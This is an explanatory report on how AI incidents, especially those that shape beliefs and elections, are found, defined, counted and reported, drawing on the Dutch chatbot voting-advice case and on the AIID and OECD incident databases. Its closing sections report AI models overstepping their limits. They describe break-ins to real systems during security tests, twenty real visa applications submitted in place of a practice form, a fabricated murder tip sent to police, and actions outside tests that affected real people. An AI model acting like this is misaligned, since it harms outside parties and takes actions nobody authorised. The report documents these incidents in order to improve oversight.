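# Learning from AI systems that already influence society: collecting cases, classifying them and deriving safety measures

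## What counts as a case and why cases are collected

Chatbots, recommender systems and text generators already affect what people believe, how they decide and how institutions act. Some of this influence is a side effect of ordinary use, and some is deliberate, as when a propagandist fills fake accounts with machine-written posts. Researchers, regulators and companies collect cases of both kinds so that they can prevent similar ones. A *case* is a documented episode or pattern in which a deployed AI system influenced people or institutions, or in which someone used one to try to influence them. *Deployed* means in use outside the laboratory, and the system includes its settings, its interface and the rules for running it. To learn from a case, someone has to find, record and classify it, test whether it had an effect, investigate its causes, act on the findings and check whether the action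 worked.

The Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 produced a case that went through most of these steps. The Dutch data protection authority found it by comparing four well-known chatbots with two established online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. According to the authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Malay Mail (2025) reported that they almost never named some other parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when the user's views matched that party's positions exactly. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, classified the episode in its account of the election as a form of misinformation, with a bias that the authority considered unintended. The authority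 measured the chatbots' answers but did not test whether they changed anyone's vote. It also did not get far into the causes, since its deputy head, Monique Verdier, described the chatbots' operation as "neither transparent nor verifiable". It urged voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice and, as Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) recounts, called on providers to stop their systems from serving as voting guides. In 2026 a minister told parliament, in an answer published in Officiële bekendmakingen, that the government was examining whether it should help to safeguard the reliability and transparency of voting aids. The authority checked chatbots again before the 2026 municipal elections and found that they often ignored local parties, though the source for this is a company's blog post, Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*.

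The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 8.4% of Dutch people aged 35 to 54 were likely to ask AI for political advice and another 15.9% might; among those aged 55 and older, the shares were 5.9% and 9.9%. The problem could therefore have reached a small minority of voters, but not a negligible one in a close election. A similar problem appeared in the United States a year later. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates before the midterm elections. Four of the five chatbots that NPR tested listed candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), and a separate study of seven chatbots found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were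 outdated or inaccurate. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings.

### The setting is part of the case

People who work on such cases often call them *socio-technical*, meaning that they arise from a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but output was lower than expected because the miners were unhappy and slowed down. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute observed and interviewed the miners and found that they had previously worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of coal it dug. The new machines needed many workers at once, which broke up these teams. An engineer examining only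 the machines would have found no fault in them, and the researchers concluded that they had to treat the machines and the miners' social structure as one system.

In a similar early case involving AI, a social network's translation software rendered a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the mistake led to the user's arrest. Two friends who saw the same mistake in a private chat would probably have laughed at it. It became harmful because someone with the power of arrest took the output for the user's own words. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which describes the case, suggests that companies about to launch such a feature clearly mark the text as a machine translation. No technical fix could rule out this sort of mistake at the time, but companies could add the label to the interface without changing the model.

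A case record must therefore show who used the system, for what purpose and what they did with the result, as well as the model's name and a copy of its output.

### The model of aviation

The practice of collecting AI failures comes largely from aviation, where airlines and regulators have archived and analysed aviation failures for decades. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that aviation distinguishes an *accident*, which involves substantial damage or loss of life, from an *incident*, which substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns a crew member first. Investigators study both, looking at human as well as technical factors. According to the same page, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this practice. Aircraft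 and training also improved over those years, so the figure does not show how much the records contributed.

In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID). In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because there was no shared record of them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, helped at first and launched the database publicly in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation founded for the purpose, later took it over. The founders also borrowed from computer security, where a public list gives each known software vulnerability an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Each incident in the AIID likewise has a number. In incident 1, YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos to children. A product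 manager planning a recommender system for children can look it up and write requirements to prevent a repeat. In incident 36, a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking because a system mistook her picture on the side of a bus for her. An engineer working on image recognition for cars can learn from this and add such images to the safety tests.

The comparison with aviation is weaker for social influence. A plane crash is obvious, but when a chatbot nudges people towards a political party, they may never know, and nobody else may notice either. This matters for much of the database. The AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early look at its contents, found that more than half of the recorded incidents involved harms to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties, while 24% involved harms to physical health and safety. McGregor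 adds that the two industries have different cultures. People in aviation report failures because they trust that the aim is to prevent a recurrence, whereas AI companies fear that a written record of harm will help someone sue them.

### Two definitions in use

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The word *alleged* carries a good deal of weight. The editors record what public sources report, word it with matching caution and do not try to settle every disputed fact. Before they admit a report as an incident, they need to be able to answer yes to five questions:

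- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Can a reader identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help to cause what happened?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A harm that has not yet occurred or been detected belongs to a separate category, the *issue*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the definition of an incident as "eventy" and reports that risks that did not fit that definition had piled up in the review queue.

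The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many national officials use, draws the line elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count something as an *AI incident* when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
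- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so. Both terms cover a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event.

The four headings don't mention persuasion or belief, so how influence cases fit under them depends on the explanatory notes. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and misinformation and disinformation come under rights. Harm to democratic processes comes under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under harm to communities in others. Two governments could therefore put the same fake video of a candidate under different headings while both following the OECD's text.

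*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The laws that require companies to report incidents use their own, narrower definitions.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It can reveal the same weakness as an accident without the harm, which is why aviation records cockpit fires that hurt nobody. The AIID and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treat near misses as incidents, while the OECD classifies them as hazards. The number of "incidents" in the AIID therefore covers different events from the number in the OECD's collection.

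For a near harm, the AIID also requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the editors count a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because the system's own safeguard worked. A case also qualifies if a cloned voice persuades a victim to transfer money and a bank employee stops the transfer. Applied to elections, the condition would cover a case in which a voter believes a chatbot's wrong registration deadline and then learns the right one from a neighbour, but not one in which the chatbot's own filter blocks the wrong answer.

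This keeps the database from filling up with machines that worked as intended. But it also leaves out how often a filter caught something and what it caught, which people designing safety measures would like to know. They have to get that information from the companies' own logs.

Harm and near misses are also hard to tell apart in practice. In an early set of labels that the AI Incident Database displays, reviewers marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown.

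### What a rule for inclusion has to settle

Anyone starting a collection has to make the choices behind both definitions again. These choices are harder for cases of influence, because the harm is often diffuse and the people affected often chose to use the system.

**Attempt or proven effect.** An *influence attempt* is a use of AI meant to change beliefs, decisions or institutions, whether or not it succeeds. An *effect* is a change that would not have occurred without the AI system. Attempts leave traces, such as accounts, posts and payment records. These traces don't show what would have happened without the system, so establishing an effect usually takes an experiment or a careful comparison. A collection that admits only proven effects will be accurate but contain very few cases, while one that admits only attempts will miss accidents, including the Dutch voting advice, which nobody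 is known to have intended. A collection can avoid both problems by admitting allegations and recording intent and evidence of effect in separate fields. The AIID partly does this for fraud. An incident can begin when a scammer directs deceptive material at a target, and a loss of money is stronger evidence of harm but is not required for inclusion.

**Single event or slow change.** Editors can check an event against a date, a place and a source. A trend has none of these, so Atherton and McGregor classify studies that report only a general pattern as issues, though they allow a bounded campaign to count as one incident. The OECD's wording is looser, and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The looser wording suits social influence better, since a slight bias in millions of answers may matter more than one spectacular fake. But it is much harder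 to apply consistently, because two editors will rarely agree on when a circumstance began.

A collection can include only harmful cases or any case in which AI influences people. A researcher who wants to know how AI persuades people needs both harmful and beneficial cases, because a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory may be using the same abilities as one that talks someone into it. The AIID and the OECD include only harmful cases, which keeps the work manageable but means someone has to decide which changes of mind are harmful. The October 2026 edition of the AIID's guide makes this a little easier by adding "epistemic integrity" to the interests that an incident can harm. The term means the ability of a particular audience or institution to know, verify or reason from reliable information. Editors can now record damage to public knowledge without identifying an injured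 individual.

**How much AI involvement is enough.** The AIID applies a *but-for* test, which excludes a case if the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one. The test is hard to apply to propaganda, because people can write false posts by hand, and a determined operator might have done the same damage more slowly. For influence operations, Atherton and McGregor use a looser standard, which requires only that AI "materially helped" to create, translate, target or distribute the deceptive content. The OECD leaves more of this judgment to the person reporting the incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with a compulsory question about how the system relates to the incident. The possible answers include direct cause,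 contributing factor, failure to act, human error, and overreliance or intentional misuse. This keeps doubtful cases in the collection and lets later readers apply a stricter test.

### Three examples

The differences between the two definitions are easiest to see in borderline cases. The table applies both definitions to three such cases and to the Dutch voting advice.

| Example | AI Incident Database | OECD |
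|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that flatters its users | Issue, until a source documents a person whom it harmed or nearly harmed | Hazard, until someone's health or another listed interest suffers |
| A propaganda campaign that nobody read | Issue, or arguably a near harm if an outsider stopped it in time | Hazard |
| A gradual shift to getting news from chatbots | Issue at most | Hazard if harm is plausible; incident if it has harmed a community |
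| Dutch chatbots that favoured two parties | Issue or incident, depending on the editor | Hazard; incident if it harmed the election or voters' rights |

Flattery, as in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, is a general tendency of a product rather than an event. Before admitting a chatbot's false or offensive answer, the AIID's editors also look for reliance, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or something similar. If a chatbot praises a user's decision to stop taking medication and the user falls ill as a result, the case is an incident under both definitions. The OECD's hazard category would already have covered the tendency itself.

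The unread campaign was an attempt that had no effect. It has an operator, a date and an AI system, but it does not meet the AIID's harm criterion. It might qualify as a near harm if a platform removed the accounts just as the posts began to spread, since the platform is independent of the system that wrote them. If people simply ignored the posts, it is hard to name anything that prevented the harm. If the campaign broke a law that protects fundamental rights, it could count as an incident under the OECD's definition even if nobody read the posts, because the breach is itself a listed harm. Leaving such failures out altogether would be a mistake, because they show what operators are trying and a collection of successes alone would exaggerate how well AI propaganda works.

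The third example may involve no harm. According to McQue, about half of American adults told surveyors that they use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. It is an open question whether this leaves them better or worse informed than their previous sources did, and applying either definition would not settle it. The AIID's rules require an event, which this shift lacks, but it could be a "circumstance" under the OECD's definition if someone can show a plausible route to harm.

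The Dutch case is the hardest to decide, and an editor could defend either including or excluding it. The authority discovered the bias by testing, and the AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside a test. But the chatbots were already in public use, and Verdier alleged that they were pushing voters towards parties that did not necessarily match their views, which would be actual harm.

The OECD's definition thus leaves more room for slow and diffuse influence, but its public monitor builds each entry from a cluster of news articles about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles are added to an event for up to four days. A change in where people get their news takes years, and it can enter such a monitor only through the occasional event that journalists report along the way.

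## Finding cases in news, court files and public databases

Almost every entry in a public database of AI incidents starts with a published source, usually a news article. The people who run these databases collect and sort reports but seldom investigate events themselves. If no journalist, court or researcher has written about a case, it will be missing, however serious it was.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a case must pass through to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI played a part in it, and somebody has to record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The biased Dutch voting advice would probably have stopped at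 the first filter if the data protection authority had not compared the chatbots' answers. Each voter saw only their own conversation, and a single recommendation does not look biased.

Losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose a dramatic event has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and a slow, diffuse one has a 50% chance. About 26% of the dramatic events would reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the slow ones. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how moderate differences at each step can produce a very lopsided collection.

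### From article to entry

At the AIID, a contributor fills in a web form about a public report, which is usually a news article but may be an academic paper, a court filing or a social media post. An editor checks it against the AIID's criteria and decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. A new incident receives a number, a title, a description and an approximate date, along with the names of the AI system, the organisations allegedly responsible and the people harmed. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nearly all records had these core fields, but the optional fields for harm type or cause were often empty.

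By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors told the AIID that they send in an article when they happen to read about an incident. Some also use keyword alerts or translation software. An entry can therefore appear long after the event. In September 2026 the AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed a new entry about a Kansas police lieutenant arrested for using a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. A local television station had reported the arrest in October 2022.

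At the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), software does nearly all of this work. The OECD described the process in 2025 as follows:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an *event*. The AIM takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a short summary of each.
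3. The models then classify every article within an event, and the event takes the most common label. If two of its three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the event becomes a new entry.

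This process covers far more countries than volunteers could. On a single day in November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* added entries from Serbia, Türkiye, Bulgaria and South Korea, among other places. But the models also select many items that few people would call cases. That day's hazards included a forecast that Germany might lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

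Members of the public submit reports to AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and editors review them, much as at the AIID. Because AIAAIC also admits controversies, it can include a disputed system before anyone has documented a particular victim. This suits cases of influence, where a public dispute is sometimes the only trace, but the looser rule makes counting harder. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, considered both collections and chose the AIID for their analysis because its data were better structured.

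The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel AIID entries by risk, cause and severity, and collects no cases of its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker inherits the AIID's sampling bias and its labels have not yet been systematically validated. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a ten-incident pilot in which the best model agreed with the two human reviewers' joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. For severity, this was a weak test because the reviewers' own agreement was only "fair".

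| Collection | Where entries come from | Who or what selects them | Latest size found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) |
| OECD AIM | Automatic news clusters | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |
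| MIT tracker | AIID entries | Takes over the AIID's selection | 1,600 incidents (November 2026) |

The AIM is more than ten times as large as the AIID, but size is a poor measure of how much harm either has found. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the AIM in spring 2026, of which 5,312 were hazards and many of the rest were duplicates or general stories. Separate charts of rising incidents can also rely on the same data. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its figures from the AI Index, which takes them from the AIID. The MIT tracker also uses AIID data, so an increase in both should be counted as one piece of evidence.

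### Duplicates, composite stories and groups

A *duplicate* is a second entry for an event already in the collection. A *composite story* is an article that discusses several events, or a general pattern, as though it were a single case. Both can badly distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases remained.

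The AIM's four-day limit on adding articles to an event causes some of these duplicates. Journalists often return to a case months later, when a lawsuit begins or a government responds, and the software may then create a new entry. In November 2026, for example, the AIM listed Australia's decision to set up an AI regulator as an incident, because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June.

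In the AIID, composite stories caused the larger problem. The same search there returned 12 matches for 2025: six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite stories. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two of the composite stories accounted for nearly all of that total. One of them was about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

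Even when editors make no mistakes, they have to choose how much to put into one entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. One covers a network of investment scams across 15,500 web domains, and another covers a man in India who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice. Fake videos of voters arriving at an airport in Kosovo are split into two incidents, one for the videos that supported the politician Albin Kurti and one for those that opposed him. An editor could reasonably have combined the two. Separate entries make it easier to compare the campaigns, but anyone counting campaigns has to apply the same rule throughout.

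Software can help match new reports to old incidents. Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested this in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), using 3,805 AIID reports about 815 incidents. Their program converts the text of each report and incident into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then ranks the incidents by the angle between their vectors and the new report's vector, smallest first. The right incident was among the top three 98% of the time, compared with 77% when the program used only titles and 58% for a standard keyword search of the full text.

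These results are good enough to save editors a lot of searching. But the program always returns a ranked list, even when a report describes something new, so an editor still has to decide whether any suggestion is right. Russo and colleagues did not test the program in the AIID's daily work. Election material is likely to be harder than their average case, because two separate fakes may involve the same politician, platform and week.

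### What news coverage misses

Journalists mostly report what is sudden, surprising and easy to explain. Mengesha and colleagues expect the best coverage for dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can speak up for themselves, such as when an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads online. They expect the worst coverage for cases like a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford a lawsuit, and the lender may replace the model before anyone has described the problem. Much social influence, such as a recommender system's gradual effect on what people read, is just as hard to report.

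Journalists' interests also shift. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the AIM's material into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go. A theme may decline because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have lost interest in it.

The people who build a collection add biases of their own. Atherton, who edits the AIID, noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and searched the local press, working backwards in time. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents of political influence in that quarter's batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of frequency, but they suggest how much a similar search might find in other countries whose local news rarely reaches the international press.

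In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Until people looked, anyone relying on the public record would have concluded that such incidents did not happen.

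### Why news reports rarely explain causes

Richards, Benn and Zilka examined whether engineers can learn from the AIID as its founders hoped, using all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025. They concluded that it falls short, because journalists seldom learn enough about a system to explain why it failed. In 9.4% of incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, so no one could ask them what went wrong. Of those incidents, 80% involved deepfakes.

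Knowing who was responsible did not help much either. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer, hoping to obtain the missing details. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports across 48 incidents, but only five met the AIID's definition of an official response. Many of the others recorded statements by victims or politicians, and some quoted a company spokesperson who blamed someone else. For instance, when *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about Gemini's inaccurate historical images. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had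 learned or would do differently.

The criticism is convincing for technical causes but weaker for cases of influence. An article about a fake campaign video may show who posted it, where it spread and how the candidate reacted, all of which a case record needs. Such articles are unlikely to show which model made the video, and they almost never show whether the video changed anyone's vote.

Some public reports are more detailed. Richards and colleagues point to a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their reports. Very few other incidents in the AIID have similar documentation.

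### Court files, inquiries and first-hand accounts

Legal documents often contain details that journalists cannot obtain, such as chat logs, contracts and internal messages. They differ greatly in what they prove.

| Source | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Civil complaint | That someone has sued, and on what grounds | Whether the claims are true |
| Indictment | What prosecutors intend to prove | Whatever the defendant disputes |
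| Guilty plea or conviction | The conduct that makes up the offence | How much the AI system contributed, unless the court examined it |
| Court ruling or sanction | The facts that the judge found | Usually, why the system made the error |
| Public inquiry | The course of events and often its causes | Questions outside the inquiry's remit |
| Account by a user or community | What people experienced and asked for | The cause, and how many others had the same experience |

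A legal complaint is the easiest of these sources to overrate. The OECD's AIM classed a lawsuit over Google's Gemini in schools as an incident because, according to its automatic explanation, the lawsuit described "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". Chat logs attached to a complaint are better evidence, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages, so an investigator should ask for the whole conversation. Many cases also end without a finding. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, but a settlement does not establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

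Criminal cases establish more facts, but often not whether an AI system influenced anyone. A British court convicted a man who had used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, hoping to move the target company's share price. The conviction establishes an influence attempt, but finding out whether it had an effect would require studying the trading data. In Zürich, prosecutors allege that a student used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small boys. If proven, this would show how he prepared, but not whether the chatbot made him more willing to attack.

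Users and affected communities often notice a problem first. In 2023, parents at a high school in New Jersey learned that students had circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and documented their dealings with the school. Their records are good evidence of how the school responded but weaker evidence about the images, which the police never recovered, although some students and staff reportedly saw them in private chats. Engineers and other insiders may know more but have more to lose by speaking. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) therefore proposes a channel for them to report failures anonymously.

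### A search protocol for a small team

Two or three people can do a useful search in a few weeks if they limit the question. For example, they might look for cases in which chatbots recommended parties or candidates to voters in three countries during one year.

1. Write down the question, the period, the languages and the rule for inclusion before looking at any results.
2. List the AI systems that people in those countries use for this purpose. A popular chatbot with no recorded cases then stands out as something to check.
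3. Run the same search terms in the AIID, the AIM and AIAAIC, and save the results with the date. The AIM allows downloads of up to 100 results, so split a longer period into parts and join the files.
4. Search the local press in its own language and work backwards from the latest event, as Atherton did for Kosovo.
5. Search court records, regulators' decisions and inquiry reports, along with any company disclosures and mandatory reports. Ask groups that hear from affected people, such as consumer organisations and election observers.
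6. Trace each story to its earliest source. Twenty articles that repeat one press release are one piece of evidence.
7. Note the date of the event and the date of publication, and mark each important fact as proven or alleged.
8. Merge entries that describe the same event, and keep composite stories in a separate file as leads. Have two people do this independently for a sample, and write a rule for each disagreement.
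9. For every confirmed case, check whether competing products behave in the same way.

Two people who search separately can also estimate how many cases they have missed, using *capture–recapture*, a method epidemiologists borrowed from ecology. Suppose one person finds 40 cases and the other 30, with 20 cases on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten are probably missing. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If both people read the same newspapers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method works better if one person starts from the news and the other from court files and complaints.

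### Signs of a skewed collection

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page offers several tools for checking the AIID, including a ranking of submitters, a map of news outlets and a chart of how long reports take to appear. A team can do the same checks on its own collection with a spreadsheet. These signs should make it cautious:

- A few people submitted most of the entries, or a few outlets published most of the sources. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector, and suspected that this partly reflected the interests of a small group of editors.
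- One country or company suddenly accounts for much of a batch.
- The most recent months look quiet. Reports may simply not have arrived yet, and the AIID's figures for past years keep changing for this reason.
- Every influence attempt in the collection succeeded, or every harm happened on a single day. Failed campaigns and slow changes are then probably missing.
- Nearly all the sources are in English, although the systems are in use around the world.

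It also helps to check the collection against a list someone else compiled for another purpose, such as a regulator's decisions for the same year. If the collection includes only two of ten relevant decisions, the team should go back to the search before counting anything.

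## Getting reports from the companies and agencies that run AI systems

Most of the evidence about how an AI system influences people never reaches a newspaper or a court, because it stays with the organisations that build or run the system. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority could only put questions to the chatbots and record the answers. The companies' own records could have settled much of what it left open:

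- *Conversation logs* would show how many people asked for voting advice and whether they questioned the answer.
- *Internal tests* would show whether anyone had checked the models for political bias before the election.
- *Complaints* would show whether users or parties had noticed the problem earlier.
- *Records of changes* to the model, its instructions or its interface would show whether the bias began with an update.

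Often no single organisation holds all of this information. If a welfare office uses a model to rank applicants, the developer has the test results, but only the office knows whom it turned down and who appealed. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, summarises a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI.) The summary lists unfinished work, including sharing information about incidents and deciding what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

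A company can also hold the records without knowing what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, found a batch that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

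That search relied on a definite marker, such as a public IP address. Political bias leaves no such marker, so a company would have to compare thousands of answers to detect it, much as the Dutch authority did from outside.

### Developers' reports on influence operations

Developers regularly publish one kind of influence case, propaganda campaigns that used their models. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) described five such campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of known influence operators' use of its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) described an operator who managed more than 100 social media accounts for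 paying clients. The operator used Claude to write the posts and to decide when each account should comment, like or share.

An outsider could hardly have learned that last detail, because someone who finds the accounts on a social network sees only the finished posts. The developer sees the instructions behind them and the drafts the operator never used.

But the developer chooses the cases, and its reports leave out a lot. They cover only operators that the company caught using its own models and banned, so propagandists who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't appear. The reports usually don't give the number of accounts the company examined, so a reader can't work out how common such campaigns are. The developer also sees little of what happens after a post leaves its system, including whether it changed anyone's opinion. The largest omission is influence without a propagandist,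 such as a political slant in the company's own chatbot. The company has less reason to report that than to report banning a Russian network, which makes it look vigilant.

Developers also share some information privately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and it is unclear how the firms use it in practice. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, has a similar focus. It lists biological and cyber misuse, autonomous action and loss of control as the risks to manage. The worrying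 capabilities covered by the agreement include those that could cause "large-scale societal harm", which might include mass persuasion, but nothing suggests that the firms interpret it that way.

### One incident, several dates

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers the behaviour of the company's own models rather than that of people who misuse them. It sorts the behaviour into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit. Two of the form submissions sent false material to public institutions.

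*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and adds that the department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered.

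In the other case, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. As Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, it reached a site where the public can send information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and filled in the form as though it might know something. The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The dates come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026):

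- **Event:** 18 July.
- **Detection by Anthropic:** 28 September, 72 days later.
- **Notice to the police:** 7 October, another 9 days later.
- **Publication:** 9 October.

The police called the delay "unacceptable", but nearly all of it came before detection. The legal deadlines below would not have shortened that part, because they start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit, and a 72-hour limit would have cut about six days from the 81-day delay. Anyone who records such cases should therefore keep the dates of the incident, its detection and the report in separate fields, since a fast report can follow a very slow discovery. Noticing the visa application in May might also have prevented the nineteen in August.

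Notifying the affected agencies had the useful side effect of giving the public two accounts to compare, which is rare for an incident inside a developer's tests. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police then published their own account, which included the dates and their criticism of the company.

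A government agency can also be the first to report an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, published an incident report on 4 August 2026 about its own evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

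### What the rules require

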